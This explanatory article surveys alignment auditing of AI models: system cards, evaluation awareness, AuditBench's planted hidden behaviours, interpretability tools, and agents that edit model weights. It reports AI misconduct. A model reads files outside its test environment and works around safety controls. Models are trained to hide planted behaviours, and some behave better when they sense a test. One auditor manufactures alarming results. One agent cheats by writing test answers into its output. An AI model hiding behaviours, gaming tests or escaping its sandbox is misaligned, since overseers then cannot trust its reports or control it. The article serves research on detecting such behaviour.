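AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing what they tested and found. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, people write about 1,150 scenario descriptions. An investigator model runs 2,300 sessions based on them, and a separate model judges the model being tested on roughly 30 qualities, including honesty and safety. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic also assessed the model's alignment before deploying it internally.

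The audit lets the company compare releases. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on this measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a slight regression from Opus 5 but an improvement over Mythos 5.

Anthropic also uses evidence from outside the audit to judge a model's risk. For Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because of the audit. Other checks also found some of the misbehaviour on the card. An outside tester saw the model use a security flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of the model caught it working around safety controls in fewer than one in 10,000 responses.

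An audit could easily miss something that rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 2,300 ordinary responses would have about a 20% chance of containing at least one case. Audit sessions should be more likely to reveal one because they are longer than single responses and try to provoke misbehaviour, but nobody can calculate how much more likely from the number of sessions.

Audits now also examine the model's internals. Researchers used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, after an early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but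 left the answer in the original language.

The same tool can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as an evaluation. This happened in 4% of transcripts from ordinary programming work. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. The measure also missed some cases on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, where it found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

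The Opus 4.6 auditors also steered the model, altering its activations at several strengths to make it less likely to represent its situation as a test. They then observed how its behaviour changed across nine evaluations. A rule that let auditors read activations but not alter them would have prohibited this part of the audit.

By November 2026, an agent was doing some of the work of examining models' internal states. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator agent used interpretability tools to review each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects an internal state to a specific choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

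Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for the behavioural scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes the model behave better, the audit overstates how well the model behaves outside tests, and a saboteur could pass by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

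### Auditors elsewhere, and how far to trust them

Google DeepMind has built a similar system for its Gemini models. *Gram* (2026) placed the models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from the model playing a role too enthusiastically or pursuing its assigned goal too hard. *Gram* also includes an experimental investigator agent. Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models in 2025. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists tests by the UK AI Security Institute among the contents of Anthropic's November card.

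Other organisations build tools for analysing what agents have already done. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes using one such tool, Docent, to compare transcripts of two OpenAI models on programming tasks. The newer model had scored lower, and in under an hour Docent traced this mostly to timeouts, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored seven percentage points higher. Because Docent works from transcripts, it can explain a score without access to the model.

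The volume of such records can leave people little choice but to use AI to analyse them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, discuss an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the transcripts, and its staff were still unsure whether the AI had told them the truth.

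Training can improve an auditor's work or only make the auditor seem more capable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for finding worrying behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming results. When they rewarded it for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Half of the training used targets with nothing to find, which taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it almost never flagged a harmless model. The training did not change the targets' weights, but it produced a more capable AI researcher.

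## Which tools help an auditing agent on the AuditBench test

AuditBench has 56 target models, each with a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had the same agent investigate each model with different tools, and counted how often it found the behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 investigator had only one hidden goal to find, and results from one target aren't enough to tell which tools help an auditor in general.

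### Building the models

Each target is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. One version of PRISM-4 gives only positive feedback when the user is a researcher from Anthropic. Another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third becomes sceptical of regulation in conversations about specific AI laws.

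The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which showed an assistant behaving in the unwanted way, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on 9%. Even 9% is surprising, because the transcripts demonstrate the behaviour without describing it.

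To make the models less likely to confess, the team had one language model extract confessions from another that was playing PRISM-4, then rewrote those replies to reveal nothing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained others with KTO, a stricter method that also trains a model away from the original confessions. After KTO, confession rates fell to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones. The team made 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

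About 11% of the training examples for the first KTO models mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, so the models sometimes wrote the user's next message after their own reply. The team retrained the models and reran every experiment, so the paper's current figures differ slightly from those in the announcement.

All 56 models show their behaviour more often than ordinary Llama does, but that can be an easy standard to meet. Sheshadri and colleagues also released a second set of models built on Qwen3 14B. (The March announcement says 32B, but the paper and later users of the models say 14B.) *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with ordinary Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage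 points more often than ordinary Qwen, after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed, so an agent that fails on one of the other six may have had little to find.

### The agent and its tools

The AuditBench investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always talk to the target and give it instructions. It keeps a research log and writes a file on each candidate behaviour, recording the suspected trigger, quotations from the target, and similar prompts that didn't set the behaviour off. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must cut the list to at most ten candidates. Another Claude model then checks whether any of them captures the planted behaviour.

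The test is lenient because the agent gets ten guesses, only one of which has to be right, and knows that there is something to find. The auditor of a real model would have to decide which of the ten guesses to believe.

The researchers compared 13 configurations: conversation alone, and conversation plus one of 12 tools. With 16 runs per model and configuration, this comes to 11,648 runs. Seven of the tools work only with text:

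- Prefilling writes the start of the target's reply, so that it has to continue from words such as "my real goal is to".
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion gives the target some plain text, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", to continue.
- Scaffolded versions of these three tools have a helper model write 20 or 100 prompts at a time. The agent can suggest a theme, and it reads all the results.
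- Petri supplies its 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations with the target.

The other five tools use the target's internals.

### Scaffolded conversation did best

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
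| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The agent needed only conversation to find behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion added nothing when the agent had to write each prompt itself. Scaffolding raised these tools' success by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points, so most of their value came from trying many different prompts.

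User sampling, which has the target write users' messages, worked well on the models that praise Anthropic researchers. With conversation alone, the agent rarely tried claiming to work at Anthropic. Some of the sampled messages began with lines like "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent then claimed to be from various AI companies and saw that the target treated it differently. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT.

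Scaffolded text completion has the highest average, but its results vary widely. With it, the agent found the behaviour in 87% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 83% on those with KTO. The overall average of 58% implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The document-trained models had learned their behaviour from plain text about PRISM-4, and having them continue plain text is a good way to recover some of it. A real model with an unwanted behaviour wouldn't usually have been trained on thousands of documents describing it.

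Models trained on transcripts and with KTO were the hardest targets. The agent succeeded on them 22% of the time, averaged over the tools. It did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and the best tool improved its success rate by only 2.1 points.

### Activation oracles

Three of the five internal tools only read activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations).

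Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the target's original model. A prompt to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the three question marks stand for activations copied from layer 18 of the target. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each copied activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h** at the matching question mark:

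**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v**/‖**v**‖

The formula gives the added part the same length as **h**. If **h** = (3, 4), which has length 5, and **v** = (0, 10), then **h**′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle continues from there and answers in words. This counts as reading the target, because the method alters activations only in the oracle and the target runs normally.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the target was following, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to predict the words just before or after the copied activations. None uses activations from a fine-tuned model, but the oracle can sometimes identify what fine-tuning added to a model. In one test, the targets were fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared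 with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Oracles also guess, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often gives an answer when it has little to go on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the question helps. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94% of the kept answers were right, but only 19% of cases produced one.

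An oracle may also work out the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that, which reveals nothing a person couldn't learn by reading the text. Bauer and colleagues retrained oracles on better questions and on activations from several layers. The new oracles were less vague and made fewer things up, but the researchers call the gain in capability marginal.

### The AI regulation case

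For AuditBench, software ran each target on 50 general prompts, such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and asked an oracle five times what the activation at each token represented. The agent then read the answers.

The oracle's clearest success was on a model that opposes AI regulation, which was trained on documents and then with SFT. In the March announcement, the success rate rose from 0% to 88%. In the corrected paper, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 14 of 16 with the oracle.

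The sparse autoencoder raised success on the same model to 8 of 16. It showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the target's bias became clear. (A caption in the March announcement says that this case involved the model that praises Anthropic researchers. That is a mistake, since the paper reports that no internal tool helped with that behaviour.)

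But the agent didn't need the target's internals to solve this case. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

### Reading and steering compared

The last two tools steer the target model at layer 40 and show the agent the normal and steered replies together. The first uses an honesty vector, which the researchers computed from a single pair of replies, one admitting to a hidden purpose and one denying it. They computed the second tool's vector by comparing a few replies that began like confessions with replies that began blandly.

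Honesty steering hindered the agent because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those false leads. But steering with the confession-style vector and activation oracles were the most useful internal tools. On document-trained models with SFT, each beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The autoencoder and the logit lens, which only read the model's internals, provided little benefit on any type of model. So whether a tool read or steered didn't reliably predict how much it helped.

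The five internal tools together raised average success from 40% to 47% on document-trained models with SFT. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with SFT, and they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on both kinds of KTO model.

A later experiment suggests that the problem was the honesty vector, rather than steering towards honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built a new vector from 50 scenarios. In each, the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The researchers collected an honest and a dishonest reply to every question.

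They also changed how the vector is applied. If **r** is the honesty direction, with length 1, one of their two methods acts only on tokens whose projection onto **r** is below a threshold *m*, and moves those to a target value *s*:

**h**′ = **h** + (*s* − **h**·**r**)**r**  if **h**·**r** < *m*

Suppose **r** = (0.6, 0.8), *m* = 5 and *s* = 7. An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4, so it becomes (4, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.8, 4.4), with a projection of 7. A token with a projection of 6 doesn't change.

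With the new steering tools, the agent found 83–91% of the behaviours, compared with 35–39% using the original honesty tool and 42–44% without steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new vector and the new methods, but they didn't test the two separately on AuditBench. They also tested only document-trained models, on which scaffolded text completion does about as well without using the models' internals. It's unclear from these results whether the improved steering would help on the harder, transcript-trained models.

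Herbster and colleagues computed their vector from the original Llama, and it still worked on models that others had since fine-tuned. They also propose leaving this kind of steering on while a model is in use, as a defence against dishonesty.

### Training the target to confess

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), including several of AuditBench's creators, tried a more direct approach in *Introspection Adapters*. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. To train one, they fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made any of the copies describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model and ask about its behaviour.

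The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier internal tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, because scaffolded text completion now scores 58% on the corrected models. A rule that let agents only read the target model would exclude the adapter because it adds weights to the model, although an auditor can detach it afterwards.

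The adapter is better at revealing a model's individual biases than the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the open copy of Anthropic's model whose goal is to score well with reward models. The model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but never disclosed that goal.

It also works less well on behaviours that were in the model before the adapter's training began. In a test of two behaviours, the target described them in 22% and 26% of replies when the researchers had planted them after training the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when they had been there from the start. An auditor of a new frontier model might face the harder case, because there may be no earlier version without the problem to train an adapter on.

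*WaXup* (2026), which also trains models to report their own behaviour, improved on its baseline for every category of behaviour in the 56 Qwen models.

### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a Claude model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well in this test but still failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap arises because a judge that knows the answer can spot a clue much more easily than an agent that doesn't. But the transcripts also show the agent failing to make use of good evidence.

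In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the auditing agent never called the tool. On document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When the agent could prefill the target's replies, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract an agent from better leads. Agents given summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents without summaries. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours relate to it. The summaries helped with models that defer to users who are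 wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. But on models that withhold information to protect animals, successful runs fell from 60 to 37.

In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One target hard-codes the expected answers to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

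Scaffolding helps mainly with the first problem, because it supplies the varied prompts that the agent doesn't write. The internal tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers filtered it in several stages, for example by discarding tokens whose autoencoder features had no common theme. The researchers expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might call the tools more often and understand what a clue means.

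### How far the results carry over

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools on one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. They checked that the Qwen models had the planted behaviours and rarely confessed to them, but didn't repeat the full comparison on those models.

A larger problem is that each target learned one specific behaviour through brief fine-tuning. Earlier research found that such training changes a small and easily read part of a model's activations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the effects of fine-tuning on behaviour are similarly concentrated in a few directions in the weights. It isolates the planted behaviour by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original and keeping only the main direction of the difference. A frontier model's unwanted behaviours may develop gradually over long and varied training, and could be much harder to isolate. If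 so, AuditBench is too easy, especially for internal tools.

The scoring could also understate an agent's ability. Llama already had habits of its own before anyone planted a new one, and an agent gets no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody planted.

The ranking of the tools could also change. In the 2025 auditing game, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. On AuditBench, the agent has no training data to search, and conversation tools do better than interpretability tools. Within AuditBench, the tool that does best on models trained on documents loses most of its advantage on models trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best represents future frontier models, and recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds.

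## When findings are used to change a model

Most of the agents described so far explain or audit a model and leave others to act on the findings, but several published in 2026 change models themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters edit itself. In *Keel* (2026), much the same group had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair smaller models that work with images. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent contributes to such edits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic built agents that invent and test training methods.

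| Agent | Reads internals | Changes inputs | Ablates or patches | Steers | Edits weights | Retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Haklay and colleagues' circuit agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| AuditBench investigator | With some tools | Yes | | With some tools | | |
| Koltcov and colleagues' agent | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| GPT-6 Astra in *Keel* | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | |
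| Qwen3.5 27B, editing itself | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Weak-to-strong researchers | | | | | | Yes |

(An empty cell means that the operation isn't a reported part of the agent's work.)

None of these agents explained and improved a model that then did the next round of research. Qwen3.5 27B came closest, but each of its sessions started from the original weights, so no edited version went on to edit itself. In *Keel*, GPT-6 Astra made a second round of edits that improved a model it had already repaired, but Astra itself did not change.

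### People acting on a report

People used automatic labels to repair networks before interpretability agents existed. An image classifier may call an apple an iPod if someone has written "iPod" on it. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures containing words that gave away the answer in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the paper that introduced MILAN. It scored 69.9% on test pictures without misleading words, but only 58.8% on a test set with them.

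The researchers used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons that responded to text and measured how much the classifier's ordinary accuracy depended on each one. Ablating neurons that responded to the misleading text raised the classifier's score on the second test set by 4.9 points, a bit less than half the difference between its scores on the two test sets.

Frontier developers can use findings in the same way. Auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian replies to mismatched training examples, which gave engineers specific data to correct. A person who reviews each finding can reject a bad one before it affects the model, but this is slow when there are thousands of components.

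### Letting an agent choose the features

Rott Shaham and colleagues relied on MAIA's judgement to select the neurons a classifier would use. They used computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed tends to appear against a particular background in the training pictures, but the pairings change in the test pictures, so a network that has learned to recognise the backgrounds does badly on the test.

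The target was ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained on these pictures, with 512 neurons in its final layer. The experiment had three steps:

1. A standard statistical method selected the 50 neurons that were most informative about breed in the training data.
2. MAIA experimented on each of the 50 to see whether it responded to a single breed regardless of background, and kept 22.
3. The researchers trained a new final classifier on those 22 neurons, using the original, unbalanced data.

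| Neurons used by the final classifier | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 73.1% |
| Statistical choice | 50 | 77.9% |
| Statistical choice | 22 | 75.7% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | 83.7% |
| Statistical choice, with balanced data | 147 | 83.0% |
| Statistical choice, with balanced data | 22 | 86.5% |

The other two sets of 22 neurons did much worse, so using fewer neurons doesn't explain the result. Of the 10.6-point gain over the original model, 4.8 points came from the statistical selection and 5.8 from MAIA.

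MAIA also roughly matched one of the methods that used balanced data, in which every breed appears against every background. But the other balanced-data method did better with the same number of neurons, so an engineer who could collect balanced pictures might not need MAIA. The experiment covered only one network, and the researchers already knew about its flaw and told MAIA to test for it.

MAIA itself only read activations and changed pictures. Its contribution to the better classifier was a list of 22 neurons.

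*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a similar process that ends in a weight edit. A weight matrix can be split into simple components,

*W* = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

where each σ is the strength of one component. The last four layers of the CLIP model in this experiment have 4,096 components, too many to inspect by hand. Software described each with up to five concepts, and GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 5 how closely they related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set σ to zero for every component rated 3 or higher, to make the model rely less on the background when classifying birds. GPT-5 mini judged only the descriptions and ran no experiments, so a wrong description could lead directly to a bad edit.

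### An agent that designs models for other AIs to read

Some agents propose a change, make it and test it without a person in between. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (2026), by Singh, Tan and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, applied this to small models that predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and age. These are mostly simple statistical models, not large neural networks. Each can print a text description of itself.

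The agent is a coding assistant, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and it may edit only the file that defines the model. It repeats four steps:

1. Change the model's code to try a new idea.
2. Fit the model to 65 datasets and compare its errors with those of other models.
3. Run 43 interpretability tests, in which GPT-4o reads only the model's printed description and answers questions about its behaviour.
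4. Record both scores and start again.

For example, one fitted model prints

*y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01

and a test asks what it predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. Harder tests ask which input would produce a given output.

Nine runs produced 467 models. The researchers ranked them and 16 existing models by prediction error, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, the best predictor among the existing models, had an average rank of 0.16 but passed 17% of a separate set of 157 interpretability tests. One of the agent's models, HingeEBM, had an average rank of 0.19 and passed 71%.

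HingeEBM achieves this partly by printing an equation with a single slope for each input, while using a more complicated formula to make its predictions. GPT-4o can often predict the model's behaviour from the printed equation, but the equation doesn't faithfully describe how the model computes its answers.

The agent also cheated by writing answers to the 43 tests into some of its models' descriptions, although the instructions forbade this. The cheating showed up as much lower scores on the separate tests, which the agent hadn't seen. It was most common with Codex at its highest effort setting.

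Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four AI agents that analyse data. The agents' average scores on 13 datasets rose by 8% to 73%, with the strongest agent improving least. Directing the agents to existing interpretability software instead made little difference. GPT-4o graded the analyses by comparing them with experts' work, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. But the result suggests that an AI can design interpretability tools that make other AIs better at analysing data.

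### Agents that invent training methods

Wen and colleagues' agents worked on a standard problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this in advance, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The usual score is the proportion of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

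The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 23% would put the strong model at 64.6% and a PGR of 97% would put it at 79.4%.

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23% in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days. The agents did 800 hours of research, which cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role left to people in this work.

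The problem suited agents because it came with a score they could try to raise. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data that significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. The agents' best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it hasn't tested whether the gains survive extensive training on other tasks.

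Agents like these can improve a model without explaining how it works. Their success is also evidence that AI is becoming good at AI research in general. Chan and colleagues cite as one sign of this that AI systems have produced better solutions to a safety problem than human experts.

### Agents that edit language models

On 2 November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that changing about 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

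The model had been getting stuck in loops while reasoning, and Astra traced the fault to two layers and edited both. A looping model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, so it gets no credit even for problems it could solve. The edit may therefore have let the model use an ability it already had. Koltcov and colleagues point out that the MIT researchers didn't compare Astra's edit with random edits of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on finding the right direction.

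In *Keel*, Astra repaired two Qwen models that answer questions about images and had the same fault of getting stuck in loops. Several copies of Astra worked independently, and software tested their final edits on 1,000 questions that none of the copies had seen. On the original weights, the copies traced the loops in both models to the output of attention in the middle layers. Once the smaller model was in a loop, the text it wrote no longer depended on the image.

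Average accuracy on six image tests rose from 48.2% to 56.1% for the smaller model and from 65.2% to 72.3% for the larger. Much of this gain didn't require a new edit, since stopping the models before they ran out of tokens and asking for an answer raised their scores to 53.5% and 71.3%. The larger model's final score includes this step, so the edit added only one percentage point. For the smaller model, the new edit was added to MIT's, which had already reached 55.0% on its own.

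Fan and colleagues had the target model, Qwen3.5 27B, repair itself. It received its graded answers to practice maths problems and could run code that read and changed its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session, either to read its activations or to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems. The software blocked any form of training.

In one session, 80.5% of the model's practice answers had hit the token limit, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model compared its activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the average difference as a direction, **u**. Its edits to the later layers made things worse, so it tried a small one in layer 8:

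*W*′ = *W* − 0.05**uu**ᵀ*W*

This is the formula for making directional ablation permanent, except that it removes 5% of the direction instead of all of it. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

A later set of sessions produced larger gains. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, software tested the edit on problems the model couldn't see. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of those edits improved accuracy significantly, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 6.6-point gain came from raising one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type.

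The researchers also tested whether the model could diagnose a fault in a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the matrix by looking for unusually large weights, one of which was 1,397 times the median. It then capped the extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the model's repair was too broad.

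Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything, and the 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues want people to evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before anyone uses it.

Koltcov and colleagues show how an edit can raise a score without improving the model. Their agent, driven by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, edited a small maths model to make its solutions to differential equations match reference answers more closely. The score, which measures overlap in notation, rose by 24–32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled on another. But the edits had only made the model's notation more like that of the reference answers, and a separate check found that it solved no more equations correctly than before.

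On a second task, classifying the emotion in short comments, the improvement was real. Macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, rose from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45. However, the researchers also reached 0.42 by using an ordinary statistical method to calculate new values for the weights the agent had chosen to edit. The agent's main contribution was therefore choosing which weights to edit. Koltcov and colleagues leave open whether an automatic search without a language model could have found the same weights.

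An agent can also intervene before training has finished. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that reads a network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective or the architecture. The company calls a DeepSeek model improving itself in this way "closing the loop". A closed loop in the stricter sense would also require the improved model to carry out the next improvement.

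### Does interpretability make models more capable?

Most of these gains came from fixing a specific fault, such as reliance on backgrounds or a tendency to loop. Simpler methods often did nearly as well. The main exceptions are the emotion classifier and the data-analysis agents, which improved because of better tools, not changes to their weights.

AI systems that do AI research today mostly work as human researchers do, by preparing data, tuning settings and running experiments on networks they don't understand. People who fear recursive self-improvement worry that, with good interpretability tools, an AI could examine millions of small circuits in its own network, adjust them one at a time and keep the changes that helped. Such repetitive work would suit AI better than making a conceptual breakthrough. They also worry that people might find it hard to monitor a system that was both studying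 and changing itself.

A common reply is that such gains have been small so far. AI has advanced mainly through more computing power, human research and many experiments, and there is little sign that direct changes to a network's internals will start to matter more.

The self-editing results give some support to both sides. They show that a model can diagnose and edit itself, and that only the largest of the four models tested did so successfully. But the edit based on reading activations gained only 1.1 points, while the 6.6-point gain came from changing one setting uniformly. Larger models might be better at finding improvements, or they might have fewer easy faults left to fix.

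Small gains could still add up if each made the next one easier. Chan and colleagues describe this with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They cite very uncertain estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The self-editing experiments can't provide an estimate of *r* for edits to a model's own weights, because no edited model carried out a second round of editing.

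### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Improving people's control over a model can also be dangerous, depending on who has it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that alignment methods work for any purpose. For example, the technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

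Ball and Hackemann find this potential at every stage of development. Filtering the training data is expensive but can remove knowledge from a model completely. Fine-tuning costs less, and its effects last. Hidden instructions and output filters are cheap and easy to change, but they control the model less deeply. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also control what a model says, and Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's changes to Grok to reflect his political views.

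They nevertheless oppose halting alignment research. Reports already link badly aligned chatbots to suicides, and models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists harm people. The danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision, and Ball and Hackemann consider alignment critical if those systems reach human-level general ability. They propose giving independent auditors access to companies' alignment methods and data, developing tests for suppressed information, and keeping enough competing models available that no government or company controls what people can learn.

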